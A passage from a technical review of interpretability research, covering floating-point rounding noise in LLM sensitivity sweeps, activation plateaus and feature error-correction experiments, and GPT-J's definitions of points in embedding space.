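| gpt-oss, AdvBench | 6.76 × 10⁵ | 0 | 2.92 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6196 | 0.6196 |
| gpt-oss, TruthfulQA | 2.63 × 10⁵ | 0 | 3.43 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9767 | 0.9767 |

A median of zero means that at least half of the steps had no measurable effect. The enormous means come from a few jumps. For example, in a sweep of 1,000 steps of 10⁻¹³ each, 999 steps might change nothing while one moves the output by 0.0001. The instability of that one step is 0.0001 / 10⁻¹³, or one billion, so the mean is one million and the median is zero, even though the output moved by only 0.0001 in total.

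If all steps are equally long, the mean instability is the total distance the output travels divided by the length of the sweep. A mean of 8.84 million therefore shows that the output moved much further than the input did over a very short sweep, but not that the output moved far.

The maximum drift for Llama on AdvBench was 1.02 × 10⁻⁴, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷ of the length of a typical final vector. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) changed only the batch size, which is the number of texts a processor handles together, in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. At later generated tokens, the float32 activations of the same text differed by a median of 7 × 10⁻⁷ of their length. The sweep thus disturbed the model about as much as adding up the same numbers in a different order would. The drift is also only about twelve times the possible rounding error of the final vector alone, which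 is modest for a network of 32 layers that each round many times.

Llama's drift on TruthfulQA doesn't fit this account. It is 143 times the AdvBench figure, and the margin also dipped during the sweep. Islam and colleagues don't explain this. A few unusual prompts could have caused it, and results for individual prompts would help test that.

The study attributes the lower means of gpt-oss-20b to larger constant regions and suggests that the model's normalisation may be responsible. These explanations are hard to judge because the two models ran on different hardware and with different numbers of prompts, and because gpt-oss-20b drifted further than Llama on AdvBench. The results show no sign of the jumps that expert routing can cause, but 20 prompts are too few to estimate how rare such jumps are.

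To make the plateaus visible, Islam and colleagues also took steps far smaller than the float32 spacing of the embedding's entries. The output stayed flat over long stretches, with sudden jumps between them. Some of these plateaus are unavoidable because, after such a small step, x + e·v often rounds to the same stored vector as before, and the model runs again on an identical input.

### Three regimes and a noise floor

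Islam and colleagues then compared directions, using the finite-step version of the directional condition number:

D(e, v) = ‖f(x + e·v) − f(x)‖ / e.

Plots of D against the step size for the 1st, 50th, 500th, 2,000th and 4,096th singular directions of Llama-3.1-8B show three regimes. In the constant regime, the step is below a threshold that depends on the input, and the output stays the same to the last bit. In the chaotic regime, rounding errors dominate, and D can exceed one million and depends little on direction. In the signal-dominated regime, the step is large enough that D varies with direction roughly as expected from the singular values.

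Islam and colleagues also tracked the difference from layer to layer. With a step of 0.1, differences along directions with high singular values grew more than those along directions with low ones. With a step of 10⁻¹⁰, differences along singular directions, single coordinates and a random direction all followed similar curves and reached very large gains in the later layers. They call this an avalanche, in which a difference that survives rounding at the input grows through the network almost regardless of its direction.

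Rounding can produce such an avalanche even if the network does not strongly amplify small differences. Suppose a step changes one input entry in its last binary digit. A few sums in the first layer then cross a rounding boundary, and each changes by the full gap between adjacent representable numbers. These sums feed into thousands of others, and soon nearly every number in the network differs in its last digits. After that, the size of the difference depends on the precision of the number format and hardly at all on the original step.

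If the output differs by about 10⁻⁴ regardless of the step size e, then D is about 10⁻⁴/e. At e = 10⁻¹⁰, D is about one million, the order of magnitude in the study. At e = 10⁻⁹, D would be only about 100,000 for the same model.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, offers a way to tell this noise floor from real chaos. Jones studies loops in which a model repeatedly receives the average embedding of its own predicted next token, and estimates the Lyapunov exponent by starting two copies slightly apart. In a simple model of the noise, the estimate is roughly the larger of two numbers, the true exponent and

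ln(√2 · noise / starting distance).

A false exponent therefore keeps rising as the starting distance shrinks, while a real one stays the same. Jones calls the model a heuristic, but it explained false signs of chaos in early runs at 70 billion parameters, where one normalisation step ran in single precision (float32).

By this criterion, the finding that sensitivity depends mainly on the step size suggests rounding noise. Jones saw the same pattern in a direct test on Qwen2.5-0.5B in float64. Slopes estimated from two nearby points became more accurate as the step shrank to about 3 × 10⁻⁶, but below that the error grew in inverse proportion to the step size. Jones does not discuss the study by Islam and colleagues, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication of that study or a reply to it.

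Khatri also measured how rounding differences change with depth. Relative to the activations, they grew by a median of 1% per layer and were about 1.6 times larger in deep layers than after the earliest layer measured. Khatri concludes that there is no exponential amplification. The measurements begin after the model's first few layers and come mostly from 16-bit formats, so they can't rule out an avalanche in those first layers. They are consistent with differences reaching the noise floor early and then staying near it.

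A noise floor can also be used to predict the step size at which the chaotic regime ends, though Islam and colleagues do not make this calculation. The first-order signal exceeds the noise when the singular value times the step is greater than about 10⁻⁴. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the largest singular value is 615.3 and the 50th is 31.1, so the chaotic regime should end at a step of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ along the first direction and 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ along the 50th. The 4,096th singular value is only about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the signal along that direction would stay below the noise at any realistic step.

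Islam and colleagues repeated the sweeps in bfloat16 and float64 and found the same overall pattern, but the transitions came at larger steps in bfloat16 and much smaller steps in float64. They correctly conclude that higher precision moves the regimes without removing them, but the move is large enough to matter. Float64 spacing is about 540 million times finer than float32 spacing, so a noise floor of 10⁻⁴ should fall to roughly 2 × 10⁻¹³.

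The paper describes its smallest perturbations as on the scale of "floating-point epsilon", which it gives as about 10⁻¹⁴. Epsilon normally means the gap between 1 and the next larger representable number, which is about 10⁻⁷ in float32 and 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in float64. By the paper's own measurements, a float32 step of 10⁻¹⁴ would fall well inside the constant regime, where the output does not change.

### Noise averaging

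Islam and colleagues propose to reduce the rounding noise by averaging. Instead of comparing two runs, they compare the averages of two groups of n runs:

‖mean of f(x + e·v + rⱼ) − mean of f(x + rⱼ)‖ / e,

where each rⱼ is a small random shift along v with a size of 10⁻⁹. Rounding is predictable for any one input, but it comes out differently for each shifted input, so the errors partly cancel. The real response to the step is nearly the same in every pair and survives the averaging.

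They tested this along the most sensitive direction, where the exact condition number is 615.3. A single pair of runs gave an estimate above 900. The estimate dropped to about 600 with n = 10, settled near that value by n = 100, and changed little up to n = 4,000.

Ordinary random noise would produce a similar pattern. If the noise is at right angles to the signal, an estimate of 900 implies noise of √(900² − 615²), or about 657. Averaging divides the noise by √n, so the expected estimate is about 649 for n = 10 and 619 for n = 100. The measured values are slightly lower, but they fall with n roughly as expected.

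This result is evidence against the idea that the earlier results show chaos in the trained model. Once the rounding errors cancel, the network responds to a small step almost exactly as its Jacobian predicts, so the excess sensitivity comes from rounding. But the test covers only the easiest case. Along the 4,096th direction, the true value is practically zero, and if the noise were equally large there, the average over 100 runs would still be about 66.

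An experimenter can also calculate the Jacobian's response, Jv, without taking small steps, by using forward-mode automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to each operation in turn. Jones compared it with an independent formula for the same derivative, and the two agreed to about one part in 10¹³. The best estimates from finite steps were off by two to five parts in a billion.

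Islam and colleagues describe noise averaging as a mitigation that adds negligible computation, but each estimate takes 2n runs of the model. Averaging stabilises a measurement of sensitivity, and they did not test whether it also makes a model's answers more reproducible.

### Where the output first changes

For the same prompt about France, Islam and colleagues used their halving search to find the largest step that leaves every bit of the final vector unchanged.

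They first searched for the threshold at 1,000 angles in the plane of the two leading singular directions. It ranged from 1.80 × 10⁻¹¹ to 7.03 × 10⁻¹¹, with a mean of 3.39 × 10⁻¹¹. The largest value is 3.9 times the smallest, which they correctly give as 4× in the figure caption but describe as four orders of magnitude in the text. Plotted in the plane, the thresholds form an irregular polygon. If a change registered only after the output had moved a fixed distance, the thresholds would form, to first order, an ellipse 1.6 times as long as it is wide.

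They then repeated the search along all 4,096 singular directions. The mean threshold was 8.96 × 10⁻¹¹, with a standard deviation of 4.12 × 10⁻¹¹ and occasional spikes to about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The thresholds show no upward trend from the first direction to the last. If the Jacobian determined the thresholds, the one along the 50th direction would be about 20 times larger than the one along the first, and those along later directions would be larger still.

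Islam and colleagues conclude that rounding sets the threshold, and the evidence supports them. They also write that this contradicts classical conditioning theory, but that doesn't follow. A condition number describes the slope of the exact function. As they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, it does not predict the step at which a bit first changes in a program's rounded results.

They place the rounding that decides whether the output changes in a cascade through the network. It may instead happen before the network runs, when the computer stores x + e·v. The following estimate is not theirs. Suppose one entry of the embedding is 0.00002. The float32 spacing there is 1.8 × 10⁻¹², so the entry rounds to a new value once it moves by more than half of that, or 9.1 × 10⁻¹³. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical component of a unit vector is 1/64. A step of length e therefore moves the entry by e/64,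 so the stored entry changes when e exceeds 64 × 9.1 × 10⁻¹³, or about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. This is close to the measured thresholds. If a step is too short to change any entry, the model receives exactly the same input, so its output cannot change.

The smallest entries usually change first because the representable numbers around them are closest together. If the entries are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, the first change should come at a step of about s × 10⁻⁹. For s between 0.01 and 0.1, this gives 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹⁰, a range that includes both measured means.

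Input rounding would also explain the other features of the data. Singular values don't matter because they contain no information about how a direction lines up with the embedding's smallest entries. The spikes would occur along directions that happen to have very small components at those entries. In a plane, each entry keeps its stored value as long as the point stays between two parallel lines, so the region where every entry keeps its stored value is a polygon.

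The simplest version is open to doubt. A polygon of this kind would have no inward dents and would look nearly the same on opposite sides, whereas Islam and colleagues describe theirs as asymmetric, with extended lobes. A change in the last digit of a tiny entry may also disappear when the first layer adds it to much larger numbers. If s is 0.01, about nine entries will have changed by the time the step reaches 8.96 × 10⁻¹¹. The threshold may then depend on both the input's rounding and whether the first layer absorbs the change.

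Counting how many entries of the stored input differ from the original at each threshold would settle much of this. If the output changes as soon as one entry does, input rounding sets the threshold. If many entries can change before the output does, rounding inside the network sets it.

Sweeps along single coordinates would be an even sharper test, because only one entry moves. If only input rounding matters, the threshold is half the floating-point spacing at that entry, which is 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for an entry of 0.01 and 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ for an entry of 0.00002. The thresholds for two such coordinates in the same prompt should then differ about 500-fold, and a coordinate step of 10⁻¹⁰, as in the layer profiles, could have an effect only if the entry is smaller than about 0.002. The runs at other precisions don't help in choosing between the two readings, since both kinds of rounding become finer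 or coarser with the format.

### Decision maps at a near-tie

These thresholds don't cover which token the model chooses. To study that, Islam and colleagues moved the embedding for "The capital of France is" to a point where the two leading tokens had almost equal logits. They then varied it in three planes, from −10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁸ along each axis in steps of 10⁻¹⁰, and recorded which of the two tokens had the higher logit at each of the roughly 40,000 grid points in each plane.

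| Plane | Neighbouring cells with different winners | Separate regions | Crossing density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd singular directions | 16.14% | 861 | 51.0 |
| 1st and 10th | 16.29% | 866 | 52.5 |
| 1st and 4,096th | 15.42% | 779 | 49.0 |

The crossing density counts how often the winner changes along a straight scan of the map. The exact function would give a smooth boundary, with about one change per scan, but the maps are far more broken up than that. They are still not pure noise, since about 84% of neighbouring cells agree, compared with half if a coin toss decided every cell, and the average region covers nearly 50 cells.

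Rounding noise at a tie is enough to produce this kind of map. By the first-order formula, the final vector moves by at most about 10⁻⁵ anywhere on the grid, while the noise in the one-dimensional sweeps was around 10⁻⁴. With the true margin set close to zero, the noise determines the winner almost everywhere. Numerical analysts see the same effect when they evaluate a polynomial very close to one of its roots, where the computed sign flips back and forth although the exact curve crosses zero only once. Islam and colleagues call the pattern fractal, but they didn't measure it at several scales, and no new structure can appear below the floating-point spacing.

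The maps also give little evidence of how often rounding decides a token in practice, because they show one prompt at an artificial tie. In the one-dimensional sweeps, the average margins stayed between about 0.5 and 1. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that in TinyLlama-1.1B, a small model, an error of 0.92 in the final vector changed each logit by about 0.026. If the ratio is similar in Llama-3.1-8B, a drift of 10⁻⁴ changes a logit by about 3 × 10⁻⁶, and the average AdvBench margin is some 200,000 times larger. This average can hide individual near-ties, but if small margins are as common as in an exponential distribution with the same mean, float32 noise should decide only about one token in 200,000.

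Khatri's results agree with this estimate. With float32 arithmetic, changing the batch size altered none of the generated tokens checked, across 5,610 texts for each of three models. With bfloat16, the same change altered the first generated token in 2.1% of texts. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* adds that internal errors were about equally large whether or not the outputs diverged, but that margins differed by orders of magnitude between the two cases. Rounding can therefore change the answers of deployed models, but mainly at 16-bit precision and at tokens where the top two candidates had nearly equal scores.

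Islam and colleagues make a much broader claim about multi-agent systems, in which several models work on a task together. They hypothesize in their introduction that numerical instability causes a significant fraction of these systems' failures, but by the discussion they treat this instability as the explanation for failure rates of 23% to 31%, figures they attribute to earlier papers on the AutoGen and MetaGPT frameworks. None of their experiments involves agents. Agents usually exchange text, so a rounding difference in one model can affect another only if it changes a token. A direct test would run the same tasks with greedy decoding, once in bfloat16 and once in float32 with a fixed order of operations, and compare the failure rates.

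## Sweeps between the internal states of two real texts

A sweep can also run the whole way from the internal state of one text to that of another. If A and B are the vectors at the last position of two prompts after an early layer, the experimenter runs the model on the first prompt with a mixture in place of A:

X(a) = A + a·(B − A),

where a goes from 0 to 1. The readout is the distance d(a) between the final vector of the altered run and that of the original run.

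Many curves of d(a) are flat on either side of a jump, whereas they would be straight, rising lines if the remaining layers responded linearly. Researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus. Some think a mechanism that cleans up noise inside the network causes the plateaus, while others suspect they mostly reflect the statistics of the points and directions that experimenters compare.

### The prediction from error correction

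Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because of a theory about how networks store concepts, or features. In this theory, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the few features present in the text. A network that represents more features than the space has dimensions must use directions that are not quite at right angles, which researchers call superposition. Because the directions overlap, each active feature also produces small false readings of many absent ones. These would build up from layer to layer unless the network could suppress small readings.

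Heimersheim and Mendel assume that roughly 100 of some 20,000 features are active at a time. In the smallest version of GPT-2, where vectors have 768 entries, a random shift of length 10 typically adds only about 0.4 along any given feature, whereas a shift of length 10 along one feature adds the full 10. They therefore predicted that a real activation would sit on a plateau, because the network suppresses the small amounts that a random shift mostly adds. They also predicted that a shift towards another real activation would change the output sooner than a random one, because it concentrates on fewer features.

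They used ten-token passages of web text and changed the vector at the last position after the first layer. To test the first prediction, they applied random shifts to real activations and to artificial points drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. (The covariance records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.) When they rotated a real activation, the next-token probabilities barely changed until about 40°, whereas rotating an artificial point changed them immediately. KL divergence flattens the start of any curve, so it cannot explain this difference.

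A rotation of 40° moves a vector by 68% of its length. Giglemiani and colleagues give a typical length of about 56 for vectors at this layer, so the plateau is about 38 units wide. In the rounding experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the constant regions ended at around 10⁻¹⁰, a distance hundreds of billions of times smaller. The differences in model and layer could not account for a gap this large.

"Constant output" also means something different at the two scales. In the rounding experiments, the final vector stayed identical to the last bit because rounding removed the step. On an activation plateau, the final vector moves, but much less than it does later in the sweep. Giglemiani and colleagues treated a plateau as over when the final vector had moved by 20, which is about 200,000 times the rounding noise in the Llama sweeps. Switching to float64 would make the rounding regions far smaller and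 should leave activation plateaus almost unchanged.

The second prediction also held in their comparison of real and artificial targets. Giglemiani and colleagues repeated this comparison with 1,000 sweeps for each kind of target. Both kinds lay about 40 units away. On average, the steepest change came after 20.6 units for real targets, roughly halfway there, and after 26.2 units for artificial ones, roughly two thirds of the way. The standard deviation was about 5 in both groups, so they overlap considerably.

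### Stable regions and their borders

Janiak and colleagues gave the first systematic description of these sweeps, using OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. They drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books and interpolated between each pair's internal states after the first layer. They divided each curve by its final value d(1), so each ends at 1, and measured sharpness by the steepest slope. If the output changes at a constant rate, the slope is 1 throughout. At a slope of 10, the output changes fast enough to cover the whole distance in a tenth of the sweep.

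Untrained models gave nearly straight curves. The steepest slope grew during training and levelled off earlier in the smaller OLMo model than in the larger one. It was also greater in larger models of both families. Janiak and colleagues measured the steepest slope for each pair and then took the median, so the result is not distorted by averaging curves that jump in different places.

Janiak and colleagues also mapped the plane through three real activations and coloured each point by how closely the model's output resembled each of the three original outputs. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. As training went on, solid patches appeared, with increasingly narrow borders between them. These patches, which they call stable regions, are far larger than the pieces into which a network's activation functions divide the space. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of units in the last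 layer switched sign between the two ends of a line, while the line typically crossed one border between stable regions.

The evidence linking regions to meaning comes from limited sets of prompts. Janiak and colleagues wrote six pairs of prompts by hand, with the prompts in each pair differing only in the last word. The three pairs they considered similar, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight curves in Qwen2-0.5B, which they took to mean that both prompts lie in one region. The three dissimilar pairs gave plateaus with a jump between them. But they classed "call her" and "call him" as dissimilar, and "pages of" and "pages in" as similar, so it is not clear that meaning separates the two groups. The contrast between the groups was smaller in larger Qwen2 models.

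They then sorted pairs of book passages by steepest slope. Pairs with a slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs above 10 ended in different ones. They count this as further evidence for a link with meaning, but the low-slope pairs are not similar in meaning. One pair has a passage about striking up a tune and another about a furniture sale, both ending in "the". After a single layer, the vector at the last position still depends heavily on the last token, so two prompts that share it probably start out close together, and any smooth function is almost straight over a short enough distance. In *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper*, a workshop version of the same work, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) are more cautious, calling the experiments preliminary and saying that the regions "may" correspond to semantic distinctions.

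### Which parts of the network produce plateaus

In October 2025, Shinkle and Heimersheim examined where in the network plateaus arise. They used GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and pairs of texts that differ only in the last token. They varied the layer where they inserted the mixture of the two texts' internal states and the layer where they read the result. With more layers between these two points, the plateaus were flatter and the border between them was sharper. For the same number of layers, the effect was stronger in early layers than in late ones.

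A mild effect in each layer can accumulate over several layers. Suppose, for example, that each layer moves a point at position a on the line to 3a² − 2a³, a mild S-shaped curve. A point 30% of the way along moves to 22% after one layer and to 0.5% after four. The slope at the midpoint grows by a factor of 1.5 with each layer, reaching about 5 after four layers and 11 after six.

To find out which component is responsible for the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the attention parts or the feed-forward parts, replacing each part's output with its average over the whole sweep. Freezing the feed-forward parts removed the plateaus completely, while freezing attention hardly changed the curves. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, also attribute the effect mainly to the feed-forward layers, partly from their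 own observations. Normalisation appears unnecessary, because a version of GPT-2 Large without it gave almost identical curves. However, that version began as an ordinary GPT-2 Large, and a model that never had normalisation might behave differently.

The freezing experiment shows that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large do not depend on softmax, at least for the example pairs. It was reasonable to suspect attention, since a saturating softmax can produce plateaus, as in the earlier three-token example. In a discussion of the results, Shinkle constructed a similar case from two vectors that each make an attention head concentrate on a different earlier token.

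Shinkle and Heimersheim also computed the Jacobian of the feed-forward parts at each step and found that its norm peaks at the border. To detect the border this way, an experimenter must therefore compute the Jacobian there.

### The dispute over random directions

Whether a direction seems special depends on what it is compared with. Real activations have a mean well away from zero and vary much more along some directions than others. If nearly all the variation lay in 10 of 768 dimensions, a direction chosen uniformly at random would have only about 11% of its length in those ten, and most of the rest might have little effect on the model. This is why Heimersheim and Mendel matched the mean and covariance of real activations.

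Lee and Heimersheim found that a line from the base to any target also subtracts part of the base, and matching the statistics did not remove this flaw. If two vectors have length 56 and lie 40 apart, a unit step from one towards the other has a component of −0.36 along the starting vector. After 20 units, the sweep has removed about an eighth of the original vector, whatever the target represents, while a sweep in a direction unrelated to the base removes almost none of it.

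The gap between real and artificial directions nearly vanished in their corrected comparison, which considerably weakens the second prediction. But both of the original directions subtracted the base, so the subtraction alone cannot explain why real targets had a larger effect in the original experiment. The experiments also differ because Lee and Heimersheim worked at layer 6 instead of layer 1 and covered every position in 128-token texts.

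The effect of a sweep may depend more on where it ends than on its direction. A line to another real activation ends on that activation's plateau, so the output has to switch somewhere along the way, and Giglemiani and colleagues measured a switch about halfway. Adding the difference between two unrelated activations to a third generally doesn't lead to a real activation. If the endpoint does matter more, a sweep between two texts shows where their regions meet but provides little evidence about whether the model is especially sensitive to that direction.

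### Directions from sparse autoencoders

The difference between two activations mixes hundreds of features, so moving along it is a crude way to test a theory about single features. Researchers can look for individual features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They call the dictionary entries latents and hope that each corresponds to one concept.

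Lee and Heimersheim shifted GPT-2's activations along autoencoder latents that were not active in the passage. Each autoencoder's latents had more effect on average than random directions drawn uniformly. Latents had more effect when their autoencoder used fewer of them per activation, and those from some of the other autoencoders had less effect than random directions with realistic statistics. Autoencoders whose training also rewards preserving the model's predictions did no better than ordinary ones, although Lee and Heimersheim had expected them to produce the strongest effects.

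An autoencoder reconstructs an activation with a small error, and Gurnee found in 2024 that this error disturbed GPT-2's predictions far more than a shift of the same length in a uniformly random direction. With the better baseline, most of this extra effect disappeared at layer 6, though the comparison varied between layers.

Giglemiani and colleagues built synthetic activations by replacing each latent of a real activation with another that is active about equally often. In a more careful version, they also reproduced the angles between the strongest latent and the others. They then used these synthetic activations as targets in sweeps from real activations.

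| Target of the sweep | Mean distance to the steepest change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Latents with matching frequency and angles | 21.7 | 6.4 |
| Latents with matching frequency only | 24.8 | 6.6 |
| Random point with matching mean and covariance | 26.2 | 5.1 |

The careful version came close to the real activations. It did better than the simpler version partly because the simpler version's targets lay further from the base. When Giglemiani and colleagues scaled the steps to the distance, the gap narrowed.

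However, both kinds of artificial activation had weaker plateaus than real ones when used as starting points. The autoencoder's reconstruction error contributed little to this difference. If latents are the features the theory describes, a plausible collection of them is not enough to give an activation a full plateau.

### Single concepts against mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, approached the baseline problem differently, by comparing shifts along single candidate features with shifts along mixtures of two. If the network has a separate threshold for each feature, a shift along an even mixture should have to be longer to change the output, because each feature gets only part of the total.

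Their main experiments rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, and read the second-to-last layer. (Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to the plateau pattern, but Gemma-2-9B does show plateaus.) For each direction, they took the median response over 30 short prompts and found the angle at which it crossed a fixed threshold. They then fitted the curve

(x/x₁)ᵖ + (y/x₂)ᵖ = 1,

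where x and y are the amounts of shift along the two directions at the threshold, and x₁ and x₂ are the amounts that each direction needs alone. With p = 2 the curve is an ellipse, and mixtures have no disadvantage. This is also the shape that first-order theory gives when the two directions have unrelated effects, since the squared length of Jv is then a sum of squares. With p above 2 the curve bulges outwards. It follows from the formula that an even mixture needs 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the shift of a single direction, once each direction is measured in units of its own threshold.

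| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra shift for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| Sparse-autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| Learned | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Averaged differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Evenly random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

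A contrastive direction is the average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. The result for unrelated activations fits Lee and Heimersheim's finding that differences between arbitrary real texts are not special. For contrastive directions, p stayed above 2 in five other models, from Qwen3-1.7B to Yi-1.5-9B. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

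The effect is consistent but small, and partial cancellation could explain it more simply. If two directions push the final vector in slightly opposite ways, their effects partly cancel in a mixture, which then needs a longer shift even without thresholds. A cosine of about −0.11 between the two effects would produce nearly the same curve as p = 2.42. The resulting tilted ellipse differs from the fitted curve by less than 1%, a difference that could easily be hidden by the fits' typical errors of up to 2%. Reversing one direction in each pair would help to distinguish the explanations. p would fall below 2 if cancellation is the cause, because the two effects would then reinforce each other, but it would stay above 2 if separate thresholds are the cause.

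Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imperfect candidates lower p, so true features may have higher values. In a toy network with known features, they measured p at 3 to 3.4. But when they made preliminary attempts to find features by maximising p, the directions they obtained did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that a value above 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* describes a later test, in the larger Qwen3.6-27B, of "J-lens" directions from a recent Anthropic paper. He and Heimersheim judged that the model's error correction does not favour these directions.

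They also concede that plateaus might not be error correction. Real activations may lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, and later layers may just pull nearby points back towards it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found correction between layers in five of seven major open model families. They suggest that a layer outputs several candidate features and later layers remove the unsuitable ones. Removing unsuitable features is different from suppressing the faint interference that superposition creates, so evidence of correction between layers does not by itself confirm the theory behind the plateau experiments.

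### Real and artificial points in newer models

Finlayson and colleagues returned to the first prediction with Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved the models' activation vectors along circles, which kept the vectors' length constant, and measured how much the output changed per unit of angle. On a circle through two real activations, the output changed slowly near each one and quickly in between. A circle through two artificial points with the same mean and covariance as real activations did not show this pattern.

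They used 128 new real pairs to test how well barrier height separates real pairs from artificial ones. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial one, where 0.5 is chance. This probability was between 0.938 and 0.984 for artificial points with matching covariance, and between 0.980 and 0.996 for points made by shuffling entries between real activations. Across a single layer, they found no significant difference in the speed profiles, which is consistent with Shinkle and Heimersheim's finding that plateaus build up gradually.

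This is evidence that plateaus do not come from mean and covariance alone, and it is much stronger than the evidence from the early GPT-2 curves. It doesn't rule out every statistical explanation. Real activations may form clusters, which a normal distribution cannot reproduce even with the same covariance, and a network could learn to treat those clusters separately without correcting errors.

Finlayson and colleagues report a second sign of correction. Layers usually lengthen real activations slightly but often shorten artificial ones. When the researchers inserted artificial activations, this difference faded over the following layers, as if the model were moving the activations closer to real ones. But each layer also adds its own update, so the activations might come to look more natural partly because the inserted vector makes up a shrinking share of the total.

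Their work also supports the link between regions and meaning with broader evidence than the hand-written prompts of Janiak and colleagues. They computed the average activations of Llama 3.1 8B on English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia text and swept along the differences between these averages. The sample activations from each language lay in a separate region of slow change. As the sweep passed from the English region to the Chinese one, the model's most likely next token typically switched from English to Chinese script.

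Finlayson and colleagues then used the regions to choose how far to push. Adding a fixed multiple of the English-to-Chinese difference often makes the model continue an English text in Chinese, but the best multiple varies from token to token. They instead moved each activation to the point of slowest change in the neighbouring region. On 10,000 tokens of general web text, the share of tokens in a script other than Chinese fell from 8.2% with the best fixed multiple to 6.6%, and the share of Chinese tokens rose from 74.8% to 77.9%. The gains are modest, but they come from a prediction made in advance using the barrier picture. Languages with different scripts are an easy case, since a single token shows which side of the border the model is on. It is still an open question whether finer differences of meaning have equally clear borders.

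## What models write at points between and beyond words

An experimenter can also replace a word's embedding with an artificial vector and ask the model what the "word" means. The answers are easy to understand but also easy to over-interpret. Greedy decoding turns smooth changes in probability into abrupt changes in the text, so a sudden change of topic during a sweep is not evidence of a sharp border inside the network.

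### Where the words lie in GPT-J

An early series of such experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 50,257 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. *Mapping the semantic void* (mwatkins, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, began by measuring where the token embeddings lie. Nearly all of them are at a distance of about 2 from the origin. Their average, the centroid, is 1.72 from the origin, and most embeddings are about 1 from the centroid.

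The post first presented this as a peculiar region, the intersection of two shells. Commenters replied that any cloud of random points in a high-dimensional space looks like this. One drew 10,000 points from a single normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, centred away from the origin. Nearly all lay about 100 from the origin and about 32 from their centre, so they also seemed to lie at the intersection of two shells. mwatkins accepted the correction.

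GPT-J's measurements closely match what random offsets from the centroid would give. If a token's offset is at right angles to the centroid, the token's length should be √(1.72² + 1²), or 1.99. Two unrelated offsets of length 1 should be √2, or 1.41, apart, and the average distance over 10 million pairs of tokens was 1.42. Another commenter, Dmitry Vaintrob, pointed out that random geometry does not explain why the centroid is so far from the origin.

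The same geometry affects how to interpret a sweep. A random point at distance 1 from the centroid is about as far from every word as two unrelated words are from each other. The midpoint between two words is only about 0.7 from the centroid, closer to it than almost any real token.

### What changes with distance

The definition experiments grew out of work on spelling. GPT-J's embedding space has a direction for each first letter, and subtracting enough of that direction from a word's embedding makes the model give the wrong first letter. To check whether the meaning survived, mwatkins pushed the embedding of "hatred" away from the "h" direction in growing steps and asked for a definition each time. At ten times the step that cancels the letter component, GPT-J still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike or hostility. At 20 times the definition was circular ("a feeling of hatred"),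 and at 40 times it was "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Definitions degraded in the same way when the embedding was pushed in random directions, so the letter was not the cause.

mwatkins surveyed the space more widely by drawing 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the centroid, from 0.018 to about 22,000, and prompted the model for "a typical definition" of each point. That makes 11,200 definitions, although the post also gives a total of 6,000.

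GPT-J defined the centroid as a person who is not a member of a group. At a distance of 1 from it, where the real tokens are, most definitions were still about group membership. Animals appeared in the definitions from about 1.2 and plants from about 2.4. Definitions varied most between 5 and 10, where many described small, round, flat or pointed objects. Beyond about 500, most were again about group membership.

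These trends come from keyword counts, but mwatkins chose the themes after reading the outputs, and one definition could count towards several themes. A plain string search for "king" also finds "making" and "drinking", so some of the smaller counts may be too high. Such errors can't explain why group membership dominates so strongly.

In a second set of sweeps, mwatkins (2024, *Mapping the semantic void II*) used greedy decoding and followed rays from the centroid through each of ten real words and on to a distance of 1,000. The ray through "broccoli" is typical.

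| Distance from the centroid | GPT-J's definition |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | A person who is not a member of a group |
| 0.51 to 0.53 | A member of the British Royal Family |
| 0.54 to 0.58 | A vegetable of the cabbage family |
| 0.90 to 1.00 (includes the real token) | A vegetable with a green head and a stalk |
| 5.9 to 94 | A vegetable with a large head and a stalk |
| 129 to 145 | A small green vegetable with a pungent smell |
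| 400 to 1,000 | A member of a group with a shared characteristic |

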